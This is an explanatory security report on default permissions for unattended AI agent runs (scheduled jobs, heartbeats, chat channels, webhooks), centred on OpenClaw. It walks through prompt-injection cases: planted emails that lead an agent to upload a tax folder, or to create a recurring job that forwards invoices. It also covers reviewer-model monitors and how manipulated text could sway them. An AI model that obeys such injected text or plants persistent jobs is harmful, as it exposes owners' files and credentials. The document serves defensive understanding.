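# Default permissions for scheduled jobs, heartbeats and external channels in AI agents

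## What unattended and untrusted entry points are

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over several steps by taking actions on a computer, such as opening files, running commands and sending messages. Most people first use an agent by typing a request and watching the result. A timer, a message from a colleague or a notice from another company's server can also start many agents, even while the machine's owner is asleep. An entry point is any route by which a run of the agent can start, including the keyboard. A run is unattended if nobody is present to answer a question, approve an action or stop the agent. An entry point is untrusted if a run that starts there can give the model someone else's text.

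Both properties matter because of what the run can access. OpenClaw is a widely used open-source personal agent that people install on their own devices. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) note in *Agents of Chaos* that an OpenClaw instance on a personal machine can by default reach every file, credential and service on it. They gave twenty researchers two weeks to probe and attack live OpenClaw agents, which they kept on separate virtual machines.

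### How an agent runs

A language model produces only text. The program around it, called the runtime, turns some of that text into action. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that each response from the model is either a reply in words or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular tool with particular parameters. A tool is any function the runtime offers, such as reading a file or sending an email. The runtime executes the call, adds the result to the text the model has already received, and sends it all back to the model, which may then make another call. The loop ends when the model replies without making another call.

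OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes the same sequence in more detail. The runtime receives a message, assembles the context (everything the model will see, from standing instructions to earlier conversation), queries the model, executes tools, sends the reply and saves the record. Tool results also go into the context, so once the agent has opened an email, the sender's words are in the same text as the owner's instructions.

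The agent's processes run on a host, meaning a machine and the user account they run under. The central process is the gateway, which runs continuously, holds the connections to chat apps and other services, and starts the agent's runs. OpenClaw uses one gateway per host and runs its scheduler inside the gateway process, outside the model, so a timed job fires only while the gateway is up.

A session is a conversation with its own stored history. OpenClaw picks the session based on where a message came from. For example, each group chat has its own session, and each run of a scheduled job normally starts a new one. The main session is the ongoing conversation between the agent and its owner. The choice of session determines which earlier text the model sees, but it does not by itself limit which files the run can open, so a run in a new session is not necessarily confined.

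### Starting a run away from the keyboard

A scheduled job is a stored task that starts the agent at a set time or interval. Examples include a morning briefing at 7 a.m., which Shapira and colleagues use, and a reminder in twenty minutes. Some scheduled jobs just run a fixed command, such as a nightly backup, without using a model.

A heartbeat also runs on a timer, but the agent only checks whether anything needs attention and stays silent if nothing does. In OpenClaw, the gateway sends the model a standing prompt, usually every 30 minutes, to work through a short checklist. If the model finds nothing to report, it returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway discards so that the run doesn't appear in the owner's chat. A typical use is watching the calendar for a meeting that needs preparation. OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends scheduled jobs for work that must happen at an exact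 time, and heartbeats for routine checks that can share one run and benefit from the context of the main conversation.

An external channel is a connection through which people or systems other than the local user can send the agent input. Examples include a chat app, an inbox and a code repository's issue tracker. The owner may well be the channel's main user, texting the agent while away from the computer, but anyone else the settings allow can also send input through it.

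A webhook is a web address where another system can post data to start a run. A mail service can use one to announce each new message, so the agent sorts it on arrival instead of waiting for the next check. OpenClaw supports this for Gmail. According to *Automation & Integrations*, a third-party guide to OpenClaw, an outside service can use a webhook either to wake the agent or to submit a turn (text for the model to act on). In the second case, the service determines what the agent is asked to do as well as when it runs.

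### The laptop example

Suppose someone installs a personal agent on the laptop they use for everything. The gateway runs under their ordinary user account. The disk contains a folder of tax documents, the login keys for a work server, and a browser with saved logins. The agent can access their mailbox and calendar. It can also run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) because the owner once wanted help installing software.

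The owner sets up a 7 a.m. job to summarise overnight mail and send the summary to their phone. The laptop has to stay on all night with the gateway running for this to work. A heartbeat runs every 30 minutes with a two-line checklist, one line about urgent mail and one about upcoming meetings. The owner also adds the agent to a group chat with two colleagues, so any of the three can ask it about dates and documents for a shared project.

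This setup is ordinary, and each step is reasonable on its own. The heartbeat runs up to 48 times a day. If the owner spends eight hours at the laptop, about 32 of those runs happen with nobody at the keyboard.

### Who is present, and who wrote the text

An entry point's trigger is a poor guide to how far to trust it, because it obscures two separate questions: whether anyone is present during the run, and who wrote the text the agent reads during it. Yet people tend to sort entry points by trigger, and to trust a timer they set themselves more than a message from outside.

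| | Only the owner wrote what the agent reads | Someone else wrote part of what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Owner present | The owner types a request to rename the photos in a folder | The owner asks for a summary of a web page and waits for the answer |
| Nobody present | A reminder at 4 p.m. to water the plants; a nightly backup command | The 7 a.m. inbox summary; a heartbeat that checks the mail; a colleague's request in the group chat while the owner is out; a webhook that announces a new email |

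The inbox summary runs unattended and exposes the model to strangers' text. Once the run opens the mail, its first useful step, the model is working with text from anyone who knows the owner's address. This entry is the most likely to surprise readers because the job looks entirely internal, with an instruction written by the owner and a start time set by a clock in the owner's own gateway.

The two questions call for different protections. A person can catch a mistake only if they are present, so an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow a specific action before the agent carries it out, works only if somebody is there to read it. Who wrote the input determines whether someone else can choose what the agent does wrong. A badly worded reminder that runs at 4 p.m. with nobody watching may do serious damage, but no adversary chose the result. The author of the web page may have planted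 instructions in it, but the owner is there and has a chance of noticing when a request for a summary leads to a shell command.

Someone can be untrusted without being hostile. The two colleagues in the group chat may be honest and still should not have access to the owner's tax folder. Shapira and colleagues use the term "non-owner" for anyone who interacts with an agent without having administrative authority over it, and they warn against treating a displayed name as proof of that authority.

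It isn't always clear whether a run is attended or who wrote the text it acts on. An owner can start a run at the keyboard and then leave, and OpenClaw's default limit on an ordinary run is 48 hours. Authorship can also become unclear over time, which is more troublesome. Shapira and colleagues describe agents that can edit their own memory files and operating instructions. If such an agent copies a sentence from a stranger's email into its notes on Monday, that sentence can look like the owner's on Tuesday.

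Little of the evidence from that study concerns unattended runs. People started most of the agents' actions, and both timed mechanisms were buggy in the version of OpenClaw that the researchers first used, so scheduled tasks often failed to start. The findings apply much more directly to the right-hand column of the table than to the bottom row.

### Terms from computer security

Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that the model may follow as if it were an instruction from its user. An email might contain, below an ordinary greeting, a line telling any AI assistant to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. This works because the model receives instructions and material as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably separates the owner's instructions from a sender's. Shapira and colleagues report that some agents complied with non-owners and disclosed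 sensitive information, but also that several agents identified an injection broadcast to them as a policy violation. An owner cannot tell beforehand whether an agent will follow an instruction injected in a given email.

Ambient authority determines how much harm a successful injection can do. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone of the right sort. File permissions on Unix work like this. A program presents no credential for the particular file it tries to open, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the account under which the program runs. On the laptop, that account is the owner's, so a run that only has to summarise mail can also open the tax folder, although nobody decided that a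 mail summary should include taxes.

A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that acts on someone else's words. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the name with a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics, so the company had given it permission to write in the compiler's home directory, which also held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it without any break-in or failed permission check.

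Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could reject the name of the billing file, but the directory holds other sensitive files, and somebody would have to add every new one to the list. It could reject the whole directory, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. He attributes the problem to the compiler drawing authority from two sources, its user and its own special permission, when it had no way to specify which it was using for a given file. He also observes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the company added the permission. Similarly, the inbox summary on the laptop became more dangerous when the owner allowed shell commands for an unrelated reason.

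The comparison with AI agents has become common. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security vendor Semgrep, forecasts that agents on the web will multiply such deputies at great speed. The comparison is good but imperfect. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and carries the right to use it. The compiler could then write its statistics with one token and the debugging output with another that the user had supplied. This works because separate pieces of the compiler's code did the two jobs, whereas in an agent one model reads the owner's request and the stranger's email together and produces a single next action. Giving the run fewer tokens still limits what a misled model can reach, but it doesn't stop the model from being misled.

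Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, because it limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused. The 7 a.m. job needs permission only to read the new mail and send one message to the owner. An ordinary user account can enforce this limit only coarsely, since everything that runs under the account has the same rights. Miller and colleagues therefore argue that least privilege requires a system that can give each running instance of a program its own authority.

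Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder, who credit the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the program fails and somebody soon complains, but if the designer forgets to forbid something, the program still works and the gap can go unnoticed for years. For example, an owner whose morning summary fails to arrive will soon look into it, but has no occasion to discover that the job that writes it could have read the tax folder all along. People disagree about whether the owner of a personal agent should have to put up with such refusals, and Saltzer and Schroeder treated their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. A design that violates one needs careful review, which may find the violation harmless.

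## How a background or remote run gets the local user's privileges

An unattended run inherits the owner's rights from the gateway, so it needs no separate grant. Every command the gateway launches on its own machine has those rights, which means a scheduled 7 a.m. mail summary can do nearly everything the owner could do in a terminal. OpenClaw can restrict some of this access with checks at several points, but the checks that matter most here are off by default.

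### One command, from trigger to effect

The gateway has usually been running for hours when the timer fires, and by default it runs as the person who installed it. On a Mac, OpenClaw installs it as a LaunchAgent, a background program that macOS starts when a particular user logs in and restarts after a crash. OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service* describes the equivalents on Linux (a systemd user service) and Windows (a Scheduled Task). An owner can make the service start through a wrapper that switches to a different account, but has to set this up deliberately.

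When a job is due at 7 a.m., the scheduler creates a run and picks a session for it. The choice of session does not limit what the run can access, and OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns against treating a session key as an authorization token. A chat message or webhook that the gateway has accepted follows the same path from this point on.

The model then reads the overnight mail. Suppose one message contains an instruction to copy the tax folder to a web address, and the model follows it by calling `exec`, OpenClaw's tool for running shell commands. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* gives the default location for running a command as `auto`, which means inside a sandbox if one is active and on the gateway's own machine if not. With no sandbox, the command starts as a child process of the gateway, and a child process normally runs under the same account as its parent. That account has permission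 to read the tax folder, so the copy goes ahead.

A command that the model starts in the background keeps running after the model has finished, and on some Linux machines the model can request a command that survives a gateway restart. Each command has a default time limit of 30 minutes, but the model can turn the limit off for a particular call.

### What the command inherits

The command can read and change any file that the account can. On the laptop, this includes the login keys for the work server and OpenClaw's folder. OpenClaw said in May 2026 that this folder contains chat logins, keys for model providers and transcripts of past conversations. It recommends file permissions that let only the owner's account read the folder. These keep out other users of the computer, but they don't stop a command that runs as the owner.

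The same folder usually holds the list of people allowed to message the agent and the policy on which commands need approval. OpenClaw advises treating anyone who can modify this folder as a trusted operator. An unsandboxed command can modify it too, so by that standard it runs with a trusted operator's access, even if a stranger's email prompted it.

Environment variables are named values that a process passes to the processes it starts, and people often keep access keys in them. According to OpenClaw's *Env vars and .env loading*, a gateway that runs as a service does not inherit variables from the owner's terminal, so a key set there may be missing. But OpenClaw also loads variables from a file in its own folder, where it recommends keeping provider keys. Commands start with the gateway's environment, minus some variables that OpenClaw filters out. Even if the filter removes a key, the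 command can read the file.

Browser logins are better protected because, by default, the agent uses a separate browser that does not share the owner's logins. However, OpenClaw offers two ways to attach to the owner's signed-in Chrome. One triggers a Chrome permission prompt on first use, so somebody has to be at the computer. The other uses a browser extension and works when nobody is there, and OpenClaw recommends it for owners who are away and need their existing logins. A shell command can also try to copy files from the owner's ordinary browser profile, though browsers usually encrypt saved passwords with a key that the operating system controls.

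A background run therefore has nearly the same access as the owner. On a Mac, for instance, the gateway may fail to reach other devices on the home network even when the same command works in the terminal, because macOS grants that permission separately. The agent may also be able to run commands on a second computer if the owner has paired it with the gateway as a node (OpenClaw's term for a connected device that can execute commands).

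### Where a check could intervene

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* lists the main controls in the order they apply to a tool call. The table adds the checks that come before and after them.

| Point in the run | What a check there can do | OpenClaw's default |
|---|---|---|
| A direct message arrives | Turn away an unknown sender | On; a timer has no sender to check |
| Session permission mode | Remove tools or limit the run to one folder | Unset, except in sessions tied to a managed copy of a code repository |
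| Tool policy | Remove `exec` or any other tool | `exec` is available |
| Choice of location | Put the command in a sandbox | Off |
| Approval | Hold the command until a person allows it | Off |
| Launch | Block dangerous environment settings; limit time and memory | Largely on; memory limits apply on Linux |
| Opening a file | Refuse what the account may not open | On, but the account is the owner's |

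When OpenClaw launches a command, it refuses environment settings that would swap a trusted program for a malicious one. On Linux, it also caps the combined memory of all commands so that they don't bring down the gateway. Neither control stops a correctly launched command from reading the tax folder.

If no sandbox is running, OpenClaw rejects commands that explicitly request one, but it runs ordinary commands, whose location is left at `auto`, on the host. A model can also attach a request for human approval to its own command, but OpenClaw ignores the request if the run began in a chat channel and the host's approval setting is off.

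### Effective access as an intersection

OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* treats the sandbox and the tool policy as separate controls, the first deciding where tools run and the second which tools exist. Together with the account and the credentials, they determine what a run can do. Consider all the actions that a run might attempt, such as reading the tax folder, logging in to the work server or sending mail in the owner's name. Let

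- *A* be the actions that the account's rights permit,
- *T* the actions that some allowed tool can carry out,
- *S* the actions that the sandbox lets through, and
- *C* the actions for which the run can get the necessary credentials, including those that need none.

An action is possible only if it belongs to all four sets, so the run's effective access is

*E = A ∩ T ∩ S ∩ C*

A filter that allows every action doesn't change the intersection, so with the sandbox off, *E* is *A ∩ T ∩ C*.

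Allowing `exec` has almost the same effect on *T*. OpenClaw's tool policy removes tools by name and does not inspect what a shell command does, so an agent that is denied `write` and `edit` but allowed `exec` can still overwrite files with a one-line shell command. *T* then covers nearly everything that a program on the laptop could do, which leaves *A ∩ C*.

*A* also largely determines *C*, because many credentials are files under the same account. A run that can read the key for the work server can usually log in to the server. It can't use a key locked with a passphrase or complete a login that needs confirmation on the owner's phone. Otherwise, the run's access depends on the account's permissions, which the owner never chose with an agent in mind.

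Narrowing any one of the filters can protect the tax folder. The owner could remove `exec` and the file tools from the job, so no remaining tool can open the folder. The owner could instead keep `exec` but turn on the sandbox, whose container gives the run a separate workspace in place of the owner's documents. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, the default container also has no network connection. Or the owner could run the gateway under a new account without permission to read the folder.

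If the owner relies on a single filter, one mistake in it can expose private files. Suppose the owner turns on the sandbox, leaves `exec` allowed, and later mounts the documents folder inside the container so that the agent can file a receipt. OpenClaw makes the mounted folder writable unless the owner specifies read-only access, and the tax folder is exposed again. OpenClaw blocks mounts of several folders that commonly hold credentials, such as the folder for server login keys, but it cannot detect which ordinary documents are private.

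A sandboxed run still needs a tool policy, because the gateway holds the connections to chat apps. If the run is allowed to use the messaging tool, it can send a message through the gateway without having access to the login. The formula doesn't cover plugins, because their code runs inside the gateway process. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* tells owners to treat them as trusted code.

Unlike the four sets, an approval prompt blocks only the individual actions that a person refuses, so it blocks nothing when prompts are off.

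### OpenClaw's defaults and the reasons for them

OpenClaw's documented defaults give a background or remote run the local user's privileges because sandboxing is off and commands on the host run without approval. Two settings remove the approval step. `security` is "full", so a command doesn't have to match a list of permitted commands, and `ask` is "off", so the gateway doesn't prompt anyone for approval. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* now recommends a single setting, `mode`, which has the same effect when set to "full".

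OpenClaw's documentation has been inconsistent about the default for command approval. In May 2026, OpenClaw described running without prompts, which it nicknames "YOLO mode", as the default on the host. Later that month, its trust page still said that commands were denied unless they were on an allowlist, with a prompt to the user. The current technical pages agree with the first account. Owners can check their own setup with `openclaw exec-policy show`, which prints the local policy, and `openclaw sandbox explain`, which shows whether a session is sandboxed.

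If a command needs approval but the prompt can't reach anyone, OpenClaw now refuses the command by default. In May, the default was to let it proceed. The change makes no difference to owners who never turned prompts on.

OpenClaw justifies its open defaults by assuming that each gateway serves one trusted operator or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools, so people who distrust each other need separate gateways, and ideally separate accounts or machines. *Security trust model* calls the absence of prompts "intentional UX" (a deliberate user experience choice) and states that it is not by itself a vulnerability.

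This default is appealing because the command uses only rights the owner already has. Without it, someone who installs an agent to sort files and set up software would have to approve a long series of harmless commands, perhaps from a phone, and might soon approve them without reading them. But a different default can work. Docker's agent runs read-only tools without asking and asks before anything else, unless the user picks another mode.

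OpenClaw also ranks what designers should address. Identity comes first: who can talk to the agent, as set by controls such as pairing and allowlists. Scope comes next and covers where the agent can act and with which tools. The model comes last because designers should assume that someone can manipulate it, and should limit the damage in advance. OpenClaw's reason for starting with identity is that most failures are unsophisticated: "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

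This order is sensible, but the defaults implement only the first part. Unknown people cannot simply message the agent, but a command on the host can do anything the account can, so little limits the damage a manipulated model can do. The identity check doesn't help in the mail summary example, because the owner's own timer started the run. In May OpenClaw advised owners to start with the smallest access that still works and widen it as they gain confidence. It also published a short "hardened baseline" that denies the shell, file and automation tools. Owners have to change the defaults to follow this advice. Whether real owners fit the single-operator picture is also disputed.

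### Why a prompt-injection chain alone is not a vulnerability

When someone reports that a planted email made the agent run a shell command, OpenClaw closes the report as needing no action unless the attack also bypassed authentication, a policy or the sandbox.

A vulnerability here means the failure of a boundary that the product is meant to enforce. OpenClaw's trust model assumes that text can mislead the model, so a misled model does not count as a failed boundary. If the policy permits `exec` without approval and the model calls `exec`, every control has worked as configured. The same was true when Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file. There is also a practical reason for the distinction. A developer can patch a faulty allowlist, but no known patch makes a model reliably ignore instructions in the mail it reads.

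Public vulnerability databases do list problems where OpenClaw had a filter that failed to block what it was supposed to. GitLab's *GHSA-7437-7hg8-frrw* (2026) records that OpenClaw's list of forbidden environment variables omitted several that control software build tools, which let hostile values influence commands on the host. OSV's *CVE-2026-53864* (2026) describes a similar gap for variables that control Node.js, a program for running JavaScript, and rates it 7.6, or high severity.

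The distinction may make no difference to what the owner loses. A stranger could get the tax folder through a gap in the environment filter or through instructions in an email that the model followed, but only the gap would lead to a security update. OpenClaw's May guidance acknowledged that prompt injection "is not solved" and can happen even when only the owner can message the agent. The classification makes the owner responsible for limiting the damage by tightening settings that are open by default.

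### What a hands-on attack adds

With the sandbox and approvals off, the main remaining defence against an injected command is that the model may recognise and refuse it. ShiftMag's *I Tried to Get OpenClaw to Betray Me* describes a first-hand test of this defence. The model caught the first attempt, but with cheaper models and the same agent, architecture and skill (an add-on that teaches the agent a task), defences that had been reliable worked only some of the time. The article withholds the attack texts, so others cannot repeat the test exactly.

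ShiftMag concludes that the security of these systems depends on the model and not on the architecture. That is too strong as a general claim, because a run without `exec` cannot execute a shell command even if a text misleads its model. But it fairly describes an installation where the other filters are open, which is at odds with a design that puts the model last. OpenClaw's advice to use the strongest current model for any agent that has tools partly supports ShiftMag's conclusion.

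The experiment compared how readily different models follow an attack. It did not measure how much of a fresh installation a misled agent's commands could reach, and OpenClaw's documentation is still the main evidence on that. Owners can check their own machines without staging an attack by messaging the agent from their phone and asking it to print the name of the account it is running under, then to list the files in a private folder.

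## Scheduled jobs that run with nobody there to approve

An approval prompt relies on what the owner knows. They remember what they asked for a minute ago and which folders are private, so they have a good chance of noticing that a command to upload a folder isn't part of summarizing mail.

When a scheduled job asks for approval at 3 a.m., nobody is there to answer the prompt. The software has to refuse the action, hold the run until someone answers, rely on an earlier approval, ask a second model, or carry on without a check. Each option loses something that a person answering the prompt would have provided.

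### Substitutes for the absent person

The simplest option is to refuse, which is the default in Hermes Agent, an open-source personal agent from Nous Research. Its `cron_mode` setting, named after the traditional Unix scheduler, controls what happens when a scheduled job triggers a prompt about a dangerous command. The default value, `deny`, blocks the command and leaves the model to find another way. The drawback is that jobs fail overnight for harmless reasons. A job that has to delete old backups may achieve nothing for weeks. Because the run continues after a refusal, the model may also reach the same result with a command that Hermes doesn't flag.

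Holding the run avoids needless failures but delays the work. Anthropic explains that in the desktop app for Claude Code, its coding agent, a scheduled task can stall on a permission prompt until the user opens that run and answers. By then, the user may already have read the mail the job was meant to summarise.

If the owner has turned prompts on, OpenClaw sends approval requests from scheduled jobs only to connected approval apps, never to chat channels, where a frequent job would keep repeating them. The run waits if an app is connected; otherwise, OpenClaw denies the request immediately. A connected phone counts as available even when its owner is asleep, so the request waits until it times out, and OpenClaw then denies it by default.

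Owners can also give approval in advance. If the owner chooses "Always allow" on a request from a scheduled job, OpenClaw creates a standing grant, which lets that job repeat that exact command without asking. The grant applies only to that agent, the job in its current form, and the command's text, working directory and requested environment. A one-byte difference brings the prompt back, as does a substantive edit to the job, even if the owner later undoes it. By default the grant lasts until the owner revokes it, but administrators can set new grants to expire after a number of days.

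A grant this precise suits a fixed command better than a model, which may phrase the same command differently each night or include the day's date. If the command changes, the run has to wait for a person again. The grant also does not restrict the data the command acts on. An approved command that pushes a project to a shared server will also publish a password file added to the project since the approval.

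Anthropic recommends that users click "Run now" after creating a desktop task, watch for permission prompts, and select "always allow" for each one. Later runs skip most of those prompts, and the user can revoke the approvals on the task's page. But the user grants these approvals during a test run under ordinary conditions, when they have little reason to refuse anything. For tasks on Anthropic's own servers, the stored prompt tells Claude what work to do, but Anthropic doesn't count it as advance approval for particular actions during the run.

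A second model can approve some commands in place of a person. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduces an optional `auto` mode, in which commands on an allowlist run immediately and the rest go to a reviewer model. The reviewer receives the command, its arguments, the working directory, the names of environment variables and an automatic analysis of the command's structure. It may allow a single low-risk execution, and OpenClaw now describes cases where it may allow a medium-risk one. Uncertain cases go to a person, and the usual fallback applies if nobody can answer.

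The reviewer doesn't receive the owner's request, so it can judge whether a command looks dangerous but not whether a job that summarises mail needs to run it. Leaving out the conversation also keeps much of an attacker's text away from the reviewer, although the command itself can carry planted instructions. OpenClaw prompts the reviewer to treat the command as untrusted data, and defers to a person if the command contains text meant to influence the verdict. This defence still depends on a model recognising manipulation, and the reviewer was needed because models don't do that reliably.

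A reviewer is easier to justify when it is added to limits that apply regardless of what it decides. OpenAI turns on a reviewer when its own staff use Codex, its coding agent, but it also requires a sandbox and restricts which network addresses Codex can contact. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an experimental agent runtime that checks unattended work more strictly than attended work. Before delivering a reply, the runtime applies only fixed rules if the operator is in the conversation, but also has a model assess the reply if a timer or an email started the run.

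The remaining option is to skip approval, and how dangerous that is depends on what other limits are in place. OpenAI's *Automations*, as of May 2026, set Codex's scheduled jobs never to ask for approval unless an organisation's policy forbids that setting. The jobs still run in the user's default sandbox. In read-only mode, any attempt to change a file or use the network fails. In workspace-write mode, a job can change files only in its project. A Codex job is as unrestricted as a default OpenClaw job only in full-access mode, and OpenAI warns that such jobs carry elevated risk.

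In Glean, a workplace search and agent service, actions that change data need the user's confirmation by default, which blocks scheduled agents (*Run actions without user confirmation*). An administrator can remove the confirmation for individual tools. The exemption applies to scheduled runs and to runs started by a new Slack message or a webhook, so an administrator who exempts a tool for a nightly report also exempts it when a message or webhook starts the run.

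### What OpenClaw stores with a job

OpenClaw calls its scheduled jobs automations. According to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*, each has exactly one of four payloads, and the payload is what happens when the job is due.

| Payload | What happens when the job is due | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| System event | The gateway adds a line of text to the main session | Nothing runs until the model next takes a turn there |
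| Agent message | The model receives a stored prompt and works on it | The job's tool list, and command approvals if they are on |
| Command | The gateway runs a fixed shell command on the host | A time limit; the agent's command policy does not apply |
| Script | The gateway runs a stored JavaScript program that can call the agent's tools | By default, five minutes and 50 tool calls |

The 7 a.m. mail summary is an agent message. A model that would normally end with "Shall I go ahead?" would get no answer at that hour, so the job could deliver a question instead of a summary. OpenClaw addresses this with its "unattended run contract", which tells the model that no one is present to clarify or approve and that its final reply must be the finished result. The model should report failures plainly and stay silent if nothing needs doing. If the job is meant to ask something, such as a daily question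 about priorities, the owner's stored instructions take precedence. That exception doesn't apply to runs started by an outside webhook.

The contract makes jobs more useful, but it changes only what the model reads, not what the run can access. It also discourages the model from stopping to ask, even though asking sometimes protects the owner.

OpenClaw's August 2026 release, described in *v2026.8.1*, began storing an explicit list of permitted tools with every new job that can use tools. If the agent creates the job, the list can include only tools available in the turn that created it, and the agent can't expand the list later. If an authenticated operator creates the job without naming any tools, OpenClaw stores `*`, which permits all tools. Older jobs keep their previous behaviour until someone edits their tool policy or recreates them.

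A job that the owner sets up at the command line can therefore have wider access than one the agent sets up for itself. This follows from OpenClaw's design, which treats the operator as trusted, but other people wrote the overnight mail that the job reads. The owner can narrow the summary job's access with the `--tools` option. The job needs a way to read mail but no messaging tool, because the scheduler can deliver the result to the owner's phone. If the agent reads mail through a command-line program, however, the list of allowed tools has to include `exec`, and the restriction achieves very little.

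Command jobs follow different rules. They run inside the gateway process, where the agent's approval prompts and tool lists don't apply, so they keep running even if the owner sets the agent's command policy to `deny`. As a safeguard, OpenClaw lets only someone with administrator rights create, change or manually start one. Because no model takes part, instructions in a hostile email cannot redirect the job, which makes a nightly backup safer as a command than as a prompt asking an agent to back things up. The weak point is the file that the command names. If the job runs `backup.sh`, anything that can edit that file controls what the next run does, and an unsandboxed agent on the owner's account can usually edit it.

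### How one manipulated turn can act repeatedly

A stored job outlasts the run that created it. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that the gateway keeps job definitions in a database, so they survive a restart. Suppose the model reads a hostile email on Monday and follows an instruction in it to create a job that forwards new invoices to a stranger at six every morning. The owner deletes the email, but the job doesn't need it and still runs every morning from Tuesday. After 30 days, one injection has produced 30 runs.

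OpenClaw prompts the agent to ask before it schedules anything. If a user keeps making the same request, the agent offers to turn it into a job, restates the schedule and task in plain words, and creates the job once the user confirms. It then runs the job immediately as a visible test. Because this behaviour depends on prompting, a manipulated model with access to the scheduling tool may create a job without asking.

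Changing existing jobs through chat requires a stricter check. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* limits such changes to listed owners and administrators. The gateway verifies the sender and issues a single-use permission that expires after 60 seconds. This stops a colleague in the group chat from rewriting the owner's jobs. However, the check can't distinguish a change the owner wanted from one prompted by an email the owner asked the agent to read, because the owner started the turn in both cases.

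The cap on tools at creation blocks one way around a chat's tool restrictions. Suppose the owner has restricted the group chat to calendar tools. Without a cap, a message there might cause the model to schedule a midnight job, which might run with the agent's full set of tools, including the shell. With the cap, the job has only calendar tools.

For jobs that use apps connected through Codex, OpenClaw also compares the captured permissions with current policy at every run. If *C* is the set of permissions captured at creation and *Pₜ* is what policy allows at run *t*, the job has

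*C ∩ Pₜ*

A job created with access to mail and the calendar loses calendar access if the owner revokes it, but does not gain access to a payments app the owner connects a month later. The job also cannot use tools that need a person present to approve them.

The cap does much less if the creating turn already had dangerous tools. In a default installation, the turn that reads the hostile email has `exec`, so the job it creates can have `exec` too. The cap also doesn't stop the job from repeating or limit what it does with a permitted tool. Forwarding invoices, for example, only requires reading and sending mail. The job also keeps the creating turn's tools when it runs unattended. An owner at the keyboard on Monday afternoon might have noticed a strange command, but nobody is there when the job runs at six in the morning.

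An expiry date limits how long a scheduled job can keep repeating. Claude Code's `/loop` command repeats a prompt inside an open session, and Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* states that its recurring tasks delete themselves after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run. Google Cloud's *Schedule chat agent executions* describes schedules that use the owner's credentials, which expire every 14 days unless the owner refreshes them. Owners can refresh the schedules of all their agents together, so they may renew a malicious one along with the rest. Hermes Agent instead withholds its scheduling tools from scheduled runs, so one job cannot create others.

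In OpenClaw, a recurring job has no end date by default. Owners can find active jobs with `openclaw automations list`, and archiving a conversation disables the jobs bound to it. OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for only seven days, which limits how long owners have to investigate them.

### Jobs on the user's machine and on the provider's servers

| Product | Where the job runs | What happens to an action that needs approval | What the job can access by default |
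|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The owner's machine | No prompts by default; if they are on, the run waits for a connected app or OpenClaw denies the action | Whatever the gateway's account can access |
| Claude Code desktop task | The user's machine | Depends on the task's permission mode; a prompt stalls the run | Local files and tools |
| Claude Code `/loop` | The user's machine | Same as in the open session | Same as in the open session |
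| Codex automation | The user's machine | No prompt; actions outside the sandbox fail | Whatever the user's sandbox mode allows |
| Hermes Agent | The owner's machine or server | Hermes blocks commands it flags as dangerous | The agent's normal tools |
| Claude Code cloud task | Anthropic's servers, unless an organisation hosts its own | A classifier decides; repeated blocks lead to a prompt that waits | Copies of chosen repositories, and all connected services |
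| Glean scheduled agent | The company's Glean service | Only tools that an administrator has exempted can change data | Whatever the user running the agent can access |

A job on the user's machine can open local files, which is often the reason for running it there, but it also depends on the state of that machine. A Claude Code desktop task runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. Its prompt is in an ordinary text file in the user's home folder, and edits take effect at the next run. Anthropic requires the user's approval each time a task changes its own prompt through the official tool, but a program that can write to the file could change the prompt without that tool.

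A job that runs on a provider's servers can't reach the user's local disk. A Claude Code cloud task, for example, starts with a fresh copy of the chosen code repositories and cannot open the tax folder on the laptop. But it can act through connectors, which are links to services such as Slack or an issue tracker. Anthropic includes all of the user's connectors by default, with permission to read and write, and anything the task does through them appears under the user's name. Anthropic also limits which internet addresses a cloud task can contact, but this limit doesn't cover connector traffic, which goes through Anthropic's own servers. A misled task that can't upload a file to an unknown website might still post the file's contents to a Slack channel. The user has to remove unneeded connectors separately.

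According to Anthropic's detailed guide to cloud tasks, a classifier model normally allows or blocks actions. The run continues after a single block, but enough repeated blocks bring up a prompt that waits for an answer, so a scheduled task may occasionally stop overnight. Anthropic's less detailed comparison of scheduling options lists cloud tasks as running without permission prompts.

OpenAI restricts credentials further when Codex runs in its cloud. The keys a user configures are available while Codex sets up the environment, but OpenAI removes them before the model starts work. The model then has no internet access by default. Because the keys are gone, an injected instruction can't make the model leak them, but this setup doesn't work for tasks that have to log in to a service partway through.

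Glean relies on checks made before a job runs. According to its *Security Best Practices for Scheduled Triggers Agents*, administrators choose which tools may change data without confirmation, and moderators decide which agents to publish if the company has reserved publishing for them. Each user then activates the schedule for themselves, or in the newer Auto mode, the creator sets the schedule, which starts when the agent is published. Glean enforces access based on the identity of the user running the agent, so people who use a shared agent do not gain its creator's access to documents.

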